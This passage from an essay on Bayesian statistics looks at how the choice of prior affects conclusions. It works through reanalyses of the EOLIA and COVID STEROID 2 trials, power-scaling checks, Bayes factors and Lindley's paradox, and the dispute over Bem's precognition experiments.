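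Penn overlooks that difference in a sensitivity analysis of this trial. Penn varied the pooled prior's two parameters over a grid and found posterior means from 0.33 to 0.52 and probabilities of exceeding 0.30 from 0.71 to 1. Penn concludes that no regulatory decision would change. That is true if the decision depends only on whether the posterior mean is above 0.30, but a probability of 0.71 would fail any usual criterion for success. Penn also centres the sceptical prior on 0.20, although the trial's hypothesis of no benefit is 0.30.

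### A trial of artificial lungs

The EOLIA trial tested ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, in patients with severe lung failure. Some patients received it early, and the others only as a last resort. Within 60 days, 44 of the 124 patients in the early group had died (35%), compared with 57 of 125 in the other group (46%). The p-value was 0.09, and the trial had stopped early for futility. Editorials disagreed about what the result meant.

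In *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the deaths under several priors. They expressed the effect as a relative risk, the death rate with early ECMO divided by the death rate without it.

| Prior | Relative risk (95% credible interval) | Probability of any benefit | Probability of at least 2 fewer deaths per 100 | Probability of a relative risk below 0.67 |
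|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly sceptical | 0.88 (0.71 to 1.09) | 88% | 78% | 0% |
| Minimally informative | 0.78 (0.56 to 1.04) | 96% | 92% | 18% |
| Moderately enthusiastic | 0.78 (0.63 to 0.96) | 99% | 97% | 8% |
| Previous studies | 0.71 (0.55 to 0.94) | 99% | 98% | 48% |

The sceptical prior carried as much information as a trial of 264 patients that had found no difference, so it slightly outweighed EOLIA, which had 249 patients. The usual formula for combining a normal prior with an estimate, applied to the log relative risk, reproduces the probabilities of any benefit to within 2 percentage points.

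How much the prior matters depends on the question. Early ECMO probably saves some lives under all of these priors. But the probability that it reduces deaths by at least as much as the trial was designed to detect, a relative risk of 0.67, ranges from 0% to 48% depending on the prior.

*Clinical trials in critical care*, a review that reanalysed many trials, found that the Bayesian and original analyses agreed in most cases, but that some results depended substantially on the prior.

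### How sceptical a sceptical prior is

Calling a prior sceptical doesn't make it so. De Grooth and Elbers (2021), in *Pick your prior*, objected to an analysis of COVID STEROID 2, a trial of two doses of dexamethasone. Its sceptical prior for the log odds ratio had mean 0 and standard deviation 0.15, and its investigators had defined an important benefit as at least 2 fewer deaths per 100. With a death rate of 38% at the lower dose, that benefit means a log odds ratio of

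ln[(0.36/0.64)/(0.38/0.62)] = −0.086

The prior therefore gave an important benefit a probability of Φ(−0.086/0.15), or 28%. Few doctors would work that out from the published prior, and many wouldn't call a prior with that probability sceptical. The posterior probability was 68%. If the prior's standard deviation is reduced from 0.15 to 0.068, the prior probability falls to 10% and the posterior probability to 26%.

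De Grooth and Elbers propose the 10% figure as a general rule, but it can produce extreme priors when the important benefit is small. For EOLIA, a 10% prior chance of at least 2 fewer deaths per 100 requires a standard deviation of 0.035 on the log scale. That prior is as informative as a trial of about 5,000 patients that found no difference, and it would reduce the posterior probability of such a benefit from 78% to 17%. Their better suggestion is to print the prior probability of an important benefit next to the posterior probability.

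Similar results under different priors can also be misleading. *Is convalescent plasma futile in COVID-19?* analysed a trial of 11,558 patients and reported a probability of benefit between 62% and 65% under vague, optimistic, sceptical and pessimistic priors. The optimistic prior was centred on 1 fewer death per 100, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the pessimistic prior on 1 more, with a standard deviation of 0.36. The results under the vague prior imply an estimate of about 0.3 fewer deaths per 100 with a standard error of about 0.9, which is less precise than either of these priors. Combining that estimate with each prior by the usual formula should give a probability of benefit of about 90% under the optimistic prior and 1% under the pessimistic one. The computation seems to have used much wider priors than the ones printed.

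### Finding the prior that changes the conclusion

Instead of choosing a few priors, an analyst can look for the point at which the conclusion changes and ask whether anyone could reasonably hold that prior. For a normal estimate and a sceptical prior with mean 0, the number of standard deviations between the posterior mean and zero is

z_post = z / √(1 + s²/s₀²), where z = |d|/s

Suppose the decision requires a probability of benefit above c, and let z_c be the matching point on the normal curve, such as 1.28 for 90%. Setting z_post equal to z_c gives

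s²/s₀² = (z/z_c)² − 1

This ratio is the prior's information as a multiple of the trial's. In EOLIA, d is −0.251 and s is 0.156 on the log scale, so z is 1.61. The probability of benefit falls below 90% when the ratio rises above 0.58, where the prior carries as much information as a 145-patient trial that found no difference. It falls below 80% above a ratio of 2.67, which is equivalent to about 665 patients. A doctor who knows the earlier research can decide whether it justifies that much scepticism.

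The conclusion of the 40-patient trial is far more sensitive to the prior. With a flat prior, the probability that the response rate exceeds 0.30 is 98.0%. A sceptical prior centred on 0.30 and equivalent to only two patients' data lowers it to 97.3%, below the 97.5% criterion. Reporting only that the trial succeeded would hide the fact that such a weak prior reverses the conclusion.

When a model has many priors, the analyst can repeat the whole comparison under every combination of them that passed the simulation check. Yamada and Fujii did this for sixteen versions of their basketball model. Rankings of the versions under different priors had correlations above 0.97, and one of two versions always came first.

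### Power-scaling

Fitting a large model again under many priors can take hours. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, offer a faster check that raises the prior to a power α near 1:

p_α(θ | y) ∝ p(θ)^α · p(y | θ)

Values of α above 1 strengthen the prior and values below 1 weaken it. A normal prior keeps its mean, while its standard deviation is divided by √α. The program already has a large number of values θ⁽ˢ⁾ drawn from the ordinary posterior, so it only has to give each one a new weight:

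w⁽ˢ⁾ = p(θ⁽ˢ⁾)^(α−1)

The weighted values then approximate the posterior under the altered prior. The program also alters the likelihood in the same way, which is similar to having more or fewer observations. Comparing the two results helps identify the problem.

| Does changing the prior matter? | Does changing the likelihood matter? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The data dominate |
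| Yes | Yes | The prior and the data conflict |
| Yes | Little or not at all | The data are weak compared with the prior |

Kallioinen and colleagues measure how far the posterior's cumulative distribution moves for each doubling of α, and treat a value of 0.05 or more as a warning. For a standard normal distribution, a value of 0.05 corresponds to moving the mean by about 0.3 standard deviations. In the 40-patient trial, doubling the strength of the pooled prior moves the posterior mean from 0.42 to 0.40, or 0.27 standard deviations, which is close to the warning level.

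Their clearest example predicts body fat from thirteen measurements, including age, weight and the circumferences of the wrist and abdomen. Every coefficient had a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and nothing looked wrong with the results. Power-scaling gave the wrist coefficient a sensitivity of 0.12 to the prior and 0.09 to the likelihood, which suggested that the two conflicted. The cause was that some measurements vary much more than others. Wrist circumference has a variance of 0.83 and abdominal circumference 102.65, so the wrist needs a much larger coefficient to have the same effect on the prediction. After Kallioinen and colleagues scaled each prior to its measurement, the wrist coefficient changed from −1.45 to −1.86 and power-scaling no longer indicated a conflict.

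Power-scaling can't move a prior's centre without changing anything else, so it can miss a prior that is tightly concentrated in the wrong place. It also has no effect on a flat prior, because a constant raised to any power is still a constant, so it would give no warning about the flat prior in the sex-ratio study.

### Changing a prior after seeing the data

Nott and colleagues think that whether it is legitimate to replace a prior that the data contradict depends on why the conflict arose. If the prior came from an earlier experiment, and the conflict leads someone to discover that the earlier results were misreported, a new prior based on the corrected results is legitimate, even though the new data prompted the correction. Kallioinen and colleagues similarly accept the change to the wrist prior because nobody had meant it to be informative. If an expert had chosen it deliberately, they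 say, changing it might not be appropriate. They also caution against adjusting priors repeatedly until the warnings stop.

*Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) argues that when the data clearly conflict with the prior, an analyst should keep it only if there are certainly enough data to overwhelm it. One solution, from Evans and Gun Ho Jang, is to list progressively weaker priors before seeing the data and move down the list only as far as necessary to avoid a conflict. The data still influence the choice of prior, but only among those the analyst listed beforehand. A robust mixture prior does something similar automatically.

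The greater danger is that a team will choose whichever prior gives the result it wants. Suppose the protocol for the 40-patient trial names a flat prior and a 97.5% criterion. The trial then needs 18 responders to succeed, and a useless drug, with a true response rate of 0.30, reaches that number 3% of the time. If the team can switch to the enthusiastic prior after seeing the data, 15 responders are enough, and the same drug succeeds 19% of the time.

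Registering the prior in advance prevents the switch and gives critics a chance to object before anyone knows which prior will help. It doesn't make the prior reasonable, since a team that registers the enthusiastic prior from the start has the same 19% chance of a false success. The sceptical prior in COVID STEROID 2 was fixed in advance, and de Grooth and Elbers still had good reason to question it.

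Goligher and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't register their analysis of EOLIA. *Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation* criticises it as an unplanned analysis with highly flexible priors, and compares the risk to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one is significant. The complaint about the priors is not very strong, because Goligher and colleagues published the sceptical result next to the favourable ones. The complaint about planning is harder to answer, because people are more likely to reanalyse a trial that narrowly missed significance, and no choice of prior corrects for that. The investigators of a heart-failure trial avoided this problem by planning their Bayesian analysis beforehand, with priors from earlier trials, as *A Bayesian analysis of finerenone in heart failure* describes.

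### What a report should contain

Many published analyses leave out even the basic facts. Kruschke (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, cites a review of 99 applied Bayesian articles in which 55.6% didn't give the settings of the prior and 87.9% had no sensitivity analysis. More recently, *A tutorial on the what, why, and how of Bayesian analysis* described the reporting of Bayesian studies in epidemiology as still inadequate. It recommends a checklist called ROBUST for simple analyses, in which three of the seven items concern the prior: whether the authors state it, justify it and test the effect of changing it. Kruschke's list is longer. The items that concern the prior amount to this:

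- The exact distribution and settings of every prior, with the reason for each.
- Data simulated from the prior, compared with what people knew beforehand.
- The posterior's central value and credible interval, with the percentage and type of interval.
- Results under other priors. For a vague prior, these should be other vague priors. For an informative one, they should include a vague prior or a range of informative ones.
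- Whether any decision changes under those priors.
- Code that other people can run, with the data where privacy allows.

For drug trials, the FDA's draft adds the prior's effective sample size to the items to report. Kruschke's guidelines rely on honest reporting and aren't designed to prevent selective analysis, so a report should also give the date the analyst fixed the prior and describe any later change.

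Kruschke asks authors to confirm that a broad prior is broad on the scale of their own data. The check matters even for his own example of a typical prior, which gives a standard deviation a lognormal(0, 10) distribution. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from about three billionths to 325 million, a range that few measurements of any kind need.

A reader should be suspicious of a prior when the report has any of these features:

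- A label such as "weakly informative" or "sceptical" takes the place of a reason, and nobody has worked out what the prior implies for patients or other observable quantities.
- Every coefficient has the same prior although the predictors have very different units or spreads.
- The alternative priors are all close to the original, or the results barely differ although the priors are as precise as the data and disagree.
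- The authors call the conclusion robust without giving the threshold for a decision.
- The prior in the article differs from the one in the registered protocol, and the authors don't explain the change.

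## The objection that priors are arbitrary

A critic can call a prior arbitrary even after the analyst has stated, justified and tested it. The critic may mean one of three things, which need different answers: that no fact makes a prior correct, that competent analysts will choose different priors, or that someone with an interest in the result can choose a convenient one.

### Three charges

A large enough trial would reveal the patients' response rate, but not whether the oncologist was right to expect 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.10, because those numbers describe her knowledge. General rules don't show whether she was right either, since the principle of indifference gives different priors on different scales. Bruno de Finetti accepted this. Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference* that,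 on his view, nobody can criticise a prior, because it records one person's belief. Cox and Mayo think this makes such a prior unsuitable for science. In a passage that Sprenger quotes, they complain that personal probability isn't focused on "the extraction and presentation of evidence of a public and objective kind". Sprenger finds the same view in Ronald Fisher, Karl Popper and the statistician Stephen Senn.

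The objection about disagreement applies even if every prior is reasonable. In the 40-patient trial, the probability that the drug beats the standard treatment is 93% under the sceptical prior and over 99% under the enthusiastic one. A regulator who requires 97.5% has to decide whose prior to use, and can't determine that from the data.

In 2008, the medical methodologist Lemuel Moyé warned that priors can be abused because information too weak to pass as evidence "will sneak in through the back door" as a prior. A drug's inventor who sincerely expects too much of the drug can distort the result as badly as one who is lying.

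### Whether opinions converge

The traditional reply to the objection that people with different priors will disagree is that their disagreement won't last. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who keep updating on the same data will eventually hold almost the same probabilities, if they initially gave probability zero to the same propositions.

The theorem doesn't say how long this takes. Suppose that 45% of patients keep responding to the drug. The enthusiast's estimate stays at 0.45, and the sceptic's approaches it from 0.30. After n patients the gap between them is

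0.15 · N₀/(N₀ + n)

where N₀ is the effective sample size of the sceptic's prior. With a standard deviation of 0.08, N₀ is 32, so the gap is 0.066 after 40 patients and falls to 0.01 after about 445. A more stubborn sceptic, with a standard deviation of 0.02, would need about 7,300 patients to come as close. The theorem covers both sceptics equally, and few drug trials are that large. Sprenger, who defends subjective priors, therefore rejects this reply as a defence of analyses with finite data. He treats convergence as a minimum that any sensible method should meet.

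The condition about zero probabilities also excludes some real disputes. If Adams were certain that the response rate is below 0.40, his estimate would never pass 0.40, however many patients responded. Less obviously, one analyst may give some probability to an effect of exactly zero while another spreads all the probability smoothly over a range. The second analyst then gives an effect of exactly zero no probability and will never come to accept it, while the first may become nearly certain of it.

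### Publishing likelihood ratios

Another reply is to leave the prior to the reader. In *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective*, Yudkowsky argues that scientific papers should report likelihood ratios instead of posteriors, and should publish the raw data so that anyone can calculate other ratios. An up-to-date posterior would have to include the evidence from every other paper, whereas likelihood ratios from separate experiments can be multiplied together. The 40-patient trial favours a response rate of 0.45 over 0.30 by 7.3 to 1. A second trial with the same result would raise the combined ratio to about 54 to 1, whatever the reader's prior.

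This works because 0.45 and 0.30 are simple hypotheses, which each give the data a definite probability. "The drug is better than the standard treatment" is a composite hypothesis. It covers every rate above 0.30, and the data have a different probability under each. Getting a single number requires averaging over those rates, and the weights in the average are a prior. If all rates from 0.30 to 0.50 get equal weight, the trial favours the drug by 5.1 to 1. If the range extends to 1, still with equal weights, the ratio falls to 2.0 to 1. Without choosing weights, we can say only that the ratio is at most 7.3, its value for the best-fitting rate.

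Steinhardt objects in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* that there would generally be infinitely many likelihood ratios to share. A paper can plot the whole likelihood if there is only one unknown, and readers can then apply their own priors. With twenty unknowns, the likelihood is too complex to read from a plot, though a reader with the raw data and a computer can still use it. A deeper problem is that a likelihood can't separate hypotheses that give the same probability to all the data so far. "The drug works" and "the drug works until next January" have a likelihood ratio of 1, so only a prior favours the simpler one.

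Publishing likelihoods is a good answer to the charge of abuse when the hypotheses are simple, because there is no prior to manipulate. It also lets people who disagree see which part of their disagreement comes from the data. But they can't draw a conclusion about a composite hypothesis from the likelihoods alone, and most scientific hypotheses are composite.

### Bayes factors and the width of the prior

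The average over a composite hypothesis leads to the Bayes factor. Let H₀ be the hypothesis that an effect θ is zero and H₁ the hypothesis that it is not. Then

BF₁₀ = p(y | H₁)/p(y | H₀) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | H₁) dθ / p(y | θ = 0)

posterior odds of H₁ = BF₁₀ × prior odds of H₁

Harold Jeffreys proposed verbal labels for Bayes factors. In the version psychologists use now, a factor between 1 and 3 is anecdotal evidence, one between 3 and 10 is substantial or moderate, and one above 10 is strong.

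As Berger conceded in his debate with Goldstein, a Bayes factor still depends on a prior. Here that prior is p(θ | H₁), which describes the size of the effect if there is one. Take n measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and let z be their average divided by its standard error, 1/√n. If the prior for the effect is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, the integral gives

BF₁₀ = (1 + nτ²)^(−1/2) · exp[(z²/2) · nτ²/(1 + nτ²)]

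Suppose there are 100 measurements and z is 2.5, so that the average is 0.25 and the two-sided p-value is 0.012.

| Prior standard deviation of the effect | Bayes factor for an effect | Probability of an effect, starting from even odds | Estimated size, if there is an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.4 | 84% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 69% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 19% | 0.25 |

Changing the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 barely changes the estimated effect size but turns weak evidence for an effect into evidence against one. The wide prior gives only a 4% chance to effects smaller than 0.5 in either direction, so the observed data have low probability under H₁. An improper flat prior is worse, because its arbitrary constant makes the Bayes factor arbitrary too.

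Someone who can choose the prior after seeing these data can raise the factor only to a point, but can lower it as far as they like. The largest possible factor is 22.8, from a prior concentrated entirely on the observed average of 0.25. Among normal priors centred on zero, the largest is 5.5. The factor keeps falling as the prior widens. This matters for Moyé's charge because, if the effect were a harmful side effect, a company could present a misleading prior, the one with standard deviation 10, as uninformative and report that the data favour safety by 4.4 to 1.

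### Lindley's paradox

The same formula explains Lindley's paradox, a conflict between Bayesian and frequentist tests. If z stays at 2.5 and τ at 1 as the number of measurements grows, the p-value stays at 0.012, which most researchers would count as evidence against H₀. But the Bayes factor changes from 2.2 to 1 in favour of an effect with 100 measurements to 4.4 to 1 in favour of no effect with 10,000, and 44 to 1 in favour of no effect with a million.

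With a million measurements, a z of 2.5 means an average of only 0.0025. That is surprising if the true effect is zero, but much more surprising if the effect was likely to be around 1. An analyst who expected effects of about 0.003 and set τ to that value would get a Bayes factor of 5.3 in favour of an effect. The paradox therefore shows the danger of asking whether an effect exists without saying how large it might be.

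It also shows that Bayes factors don't converge as estimates do, since the penalty for a wide prior remains however much data there are. This matters less when an effect is real, because the evidence then grows much faster than the penalty. Suppose the true effect is 0.1, each study's average equals it, and τ is 1. The Bayes factor favours no effect by 6 to 1 after 100 measurements, but it favours an effect by 4.7 to 1 after 1,000 and by about 490 to 1 after 2,000. Wagenmakers, Marsman and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I*, defend default priors on these grounds. They say that the tests mislead only when a small sample, a small true effect and a prior that expects a large one occur together. But small samples and small effects are common in psychology.

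### The dispute over precognition

Daryl Bem's experiments on sensing the future became the best-known case of a Bayes factor that depends on its prior. Bem ran nine experiments and reported significant results in eight. In one experiment, 100 people guessed which side of a screen would show a picture that a computer had not yet placed. They were right 53.1% of the time when the picture was erotic.

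In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) used 10⁻²⁰ as an illustrative prior probability that precognition exists, and gave public reasons for a very low number. Nobody knows of a mechanism, and casinos make money even though, by their calculation, a roulette player who could foresee the colour 53.1% of the time, starting with €100 and betting €10 a spin, would have a 48.6% chance of reaching €1 million before going broke. These are good reasons for doubt, but they don't explain why the prior should be 10⁻²⁰ rather than 10⁻⁶.

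They used a default prior for the effect size, the standard Cauchy distribution, because they didn't feel qualified to say how strong precognition would be. Of ten tests, one gave substantial evidence for precognition, three gave substantial evidence against it, and six gave only anecdotal evidence. *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor* criticises this habit of leaving out prior knowledge, borrowing Leonard Savage's gibe about people who "make the Bayesian omelet without breaking the Bayesian egg".

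Bem and two Bayesian statisticians, Utts and Johnson, replied in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*. They pointed out that the Cauchy prior puts a lot of probability on enormous effects, with 57% on effects larger than 0.8 standard deviations and 6% on effects larger than 10. Typical effects in psychology are 0.2 to 0.3, and earlier studies of telepathy and premonition had reported similar sizes. They therefore used a normal prior with 90% of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5, so its standard deviation was 0.30.

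| | Standard Cauchy prior | Normal prior, standard deviation 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior chance of an effect larger than 0.8 | 57% | under 1% |
| Bayes factor for precognition, experiment 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Experiment 7, the weakest | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Experiment 9, the strongest | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| All nine multiplied together | 0.63 | 13,669 |

The two priors typically differ by a factor of three for a single experiment. Three to the ninth power is about 20,000, which explains the large gap in the last row.

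*Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* calls the multiplication a statistical mistake because nobody updated the prior between experiments. The multiplication is valid if the nine effects are unrelated draws from the prior, and Bem and colleagues had stated that assumption. It is an odd assumption about a single human ability. If the effect has one size, the result of the first experiment should sharpen the forecast for the second, which raises the second's Bayes factor from 3.45 to about 11. Updating this way through all nine experiments, using the published test statistics, gives a combined factor of roughly 100 million with the normal prior and tens of millions with the Cauchy prior. Correcting the mistake makes the case for precognition much stronger and brings the results from the two priors close to agreement.

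The argument about the Cauchy prior was therefore less important than it seemed. If the data were sound, someone who began with a probability of one in a million should have ended at about 100 to 1 in favour of precognition, while someone who began at 10⁻²⁰ should still have put it at about one in a trillion. But this calculation assumes that the likelihood is right, and Wagenmakers and colleagues had also given reasons to doubt that. Bem had tried several kinds of picture and had tested men and women separately, and nobody could know how many other comparisons he had left out. Selective reporting inflates Bayes factors as well as the significance of p-values.

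New data settled the matter better than arguing about the old data did. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, repeated the picture experiment with a protocol that 15 believers in the original result and 14 sceptics had agreed on. They fixed three priors for the success rate in advance. One was flat from 50% to 100%, one translated the prior of Bem and colleagues, and one came from Bem's own data. They would accept a conclusion only if all three Bayes factors exceeded 25 in the same direction and a frequentist test agreed. In 37,836 trials, 2,115 people guessed right 49.89% of the time, and all four tests favoured chance. The published totals imply Bayes factors of about 210, 70 and 180 respectively. These differ by a factor of three, but all exceed 25, so the choice among the three priors doesn't change the conclusion.

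A later project provides a real example of Lindley's paradox. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) reports three more replications with 26,483 participants. The first didn't reproduce Bem's result but hinted at the opposite one, with 49.48% correct. The second, with 127,000 trials, got 49.65%, which is significantly below chance (p = 0.013). With a flat prior on the success rate, this result would nevertheless have favoured pure chance by about 13 to 1, while with a prior taken from the first study it would have favoured a real deviation by about 9 to 1. The third study, with 217,800 trials, got 50.07%, so the flat prior gave the better guidance here, though mostly by luck, since it put weight on success rates that no one on either side believed in.

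### How much experts' priors differ

Stefan and colleagues measured how often reasonable priors lead to different conclusions in ordinary psychology research. They used the chips method to ask six researchers at the University of Amsterdam what a small-to-medium effect looks like in their fields. The effect size each researcher considered most likely ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations. Stefan and colleagues then applied the six priors, and a default, to 855 published t-tests and 855 published correlations.

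For most pairs of priors, the Bayes factors favoured the same hypothesis in over 90% of tests. One social psychologist, who expected effects close to zero, agreed with the others less often, but still in at least 77.5% of the correlations and 87.7% of the t-tests. Agreement was lower on whether the evidence was strong (a Bayes factor above 10 or below 1/10). Several pairs agreed in 80% of tests or fewer, and the social psychologist agreed with one colleague in only 47%. The social psychologist's prior seldom gives strong evidence for the null hypothesis because a tiny effect is hard to distinguish from none. No test produced strong evidence for an effect under one prior and strong evidence against it under another.

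Large differences between Bayes factors often had no practical meaning. For a correlation of 0.3 among 260 people, one expert's prior gave a factor of 110,157 and another's gave 60,436, but both leave no serious doubt about the correlation.

These rates probably understate disagreement over a real question. The six researchers worked at the same university, and Stefan and colleagues told them to assume that the effect existed, was positive and was small to medium. The two sides in the Bem dispute differed most on those points. Experts can differ widely on a specific question. For a planned trial in infants with bronchiolitis, *Remote, real-time expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution* reports that the experts' forecasts of hospital admissions varied greatly in centre and width. Most thought the treatment would help slightly, and discussion made the group less sure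 by how much. *Expert Elicitation for Latent Growth Curve Models* found substantial differences among 14 experts on how stress symptoms develop in children with burns.

Analysts therefore do disagree about priors, but they disagree less often about conclusions. Readers have most reason to worry when the effect is small or the evidence is close to a threshold.

### Whether choosing a likelihood is just as arbitrary

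Bayesians, including Gelman, often answer that the likelihood is a choice too. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* adds that researchers have mostly managed to tell reasonable models from bad ones. Stefan and colleagues want researchers to scrutinize the prior as closely as the rest of the model.

Rejecting priors because no fact makes them correct would also mean rejecting nearly all of statistics. This argument is weaker as a defence of a particular prior, because data can usually test a likelihood many times over. Each of the 40 patients provides some evidence on whether responses are independent, but the trial has only one response rate, so the oncologist's prior gets a single test. Hierarchical priors are an exception, because the eight schools or the 23,551 Cochrane trials supply many true effects to compare with the prior. Such a prior describes variation in the world, so it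 can be factually wrong. To apply it to a new trial, the analyst still has to judge that the trial belongs with the old ones.

### Judging priors by their predictions

In the 40-patient trial, the Bayes factor favours Baker's prior over Adams's by 2.2 to 1, which is some evidence that Baker is the better judge but too little to show it. If ten successive trials of different drugs each favoured Baker by that much, the ratio would exceed 2,000 to 1. Veen, Stoel and colleagues (2018) applied this idea in *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs*, ranking regional directors of a large financial institution by how well the directors had predicted turnover.

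So de Finetti's view needs a qualification. A prior may faithfully record someone's belief, but others have reason to ignore a person whose beliefs keep proving wrong. Facts can show that a prior was a poor forecast, even though they can't make any prior uniquely correct. Stefan and colleagues add that these comparisons should guide the choice or weighting of experts for future studies. Using them to pick a prior for the data that produced them would let those data influence their own prior, which Moyé warned against.

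### Using a set of priors

An analyst who can't defend one prior can use a whole set and report the range of posteriors. Suppose the critics of the 40-patient trial agree that the prior should carry as much information as 20 patients, but agree only that its mean lies between 0.20 and 0.50. For a prior mean of m, the posterior mean is (20m + 18)/60, so it ranges from 0.37 to 0.47. If they can't agree on the prior mean at all, the posterior mean ranges from 0.30 to 0.63.

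If the priors have an effective sample size of N₀ and any mean from 0 to 1, the range of posterior means after n patients has a width of N₀/(N₀ + n). With N₀ = 20, the width falls from 0.33 with 40 patients to 0.05 with 400. But if the set also includes priors of every effective sample size, the range runs from 0 to 1 however many patients there are. The analyst must therefore exclude some priors to learn from the data, and critics can dispute which ones. That dispute is usually easier to settle than one over a single prior, since people who can't agree on a best guess may still agree on what is absurd.

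The main drawback is that the analysis may be inconclusive. In the 40-patient trial, a company that had to satisfy both the sceptic and the enthusiast would neither pass nor fail. It could recruit more patients. If 45% of 80 patients responded, even the sceptic would be 99% sure.

Using a set of priors is the most direct answer to the objection that people disagree about priors, because the result then reflects their disagreement. It also answers the objection that analysts can choose a prior to get the result they want, provided that opponents help choose the set. Kekecs and colleagues required agreement under three priors, including one from Bem's side, so neither side could win by its choice of prior. Their experiment could have ended without a conclusion, so they planned for up to 136,080 trials to make that unlikely. The protection is much weaker when a company picks its own three priors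 and reports that they lead to the same conclusion.
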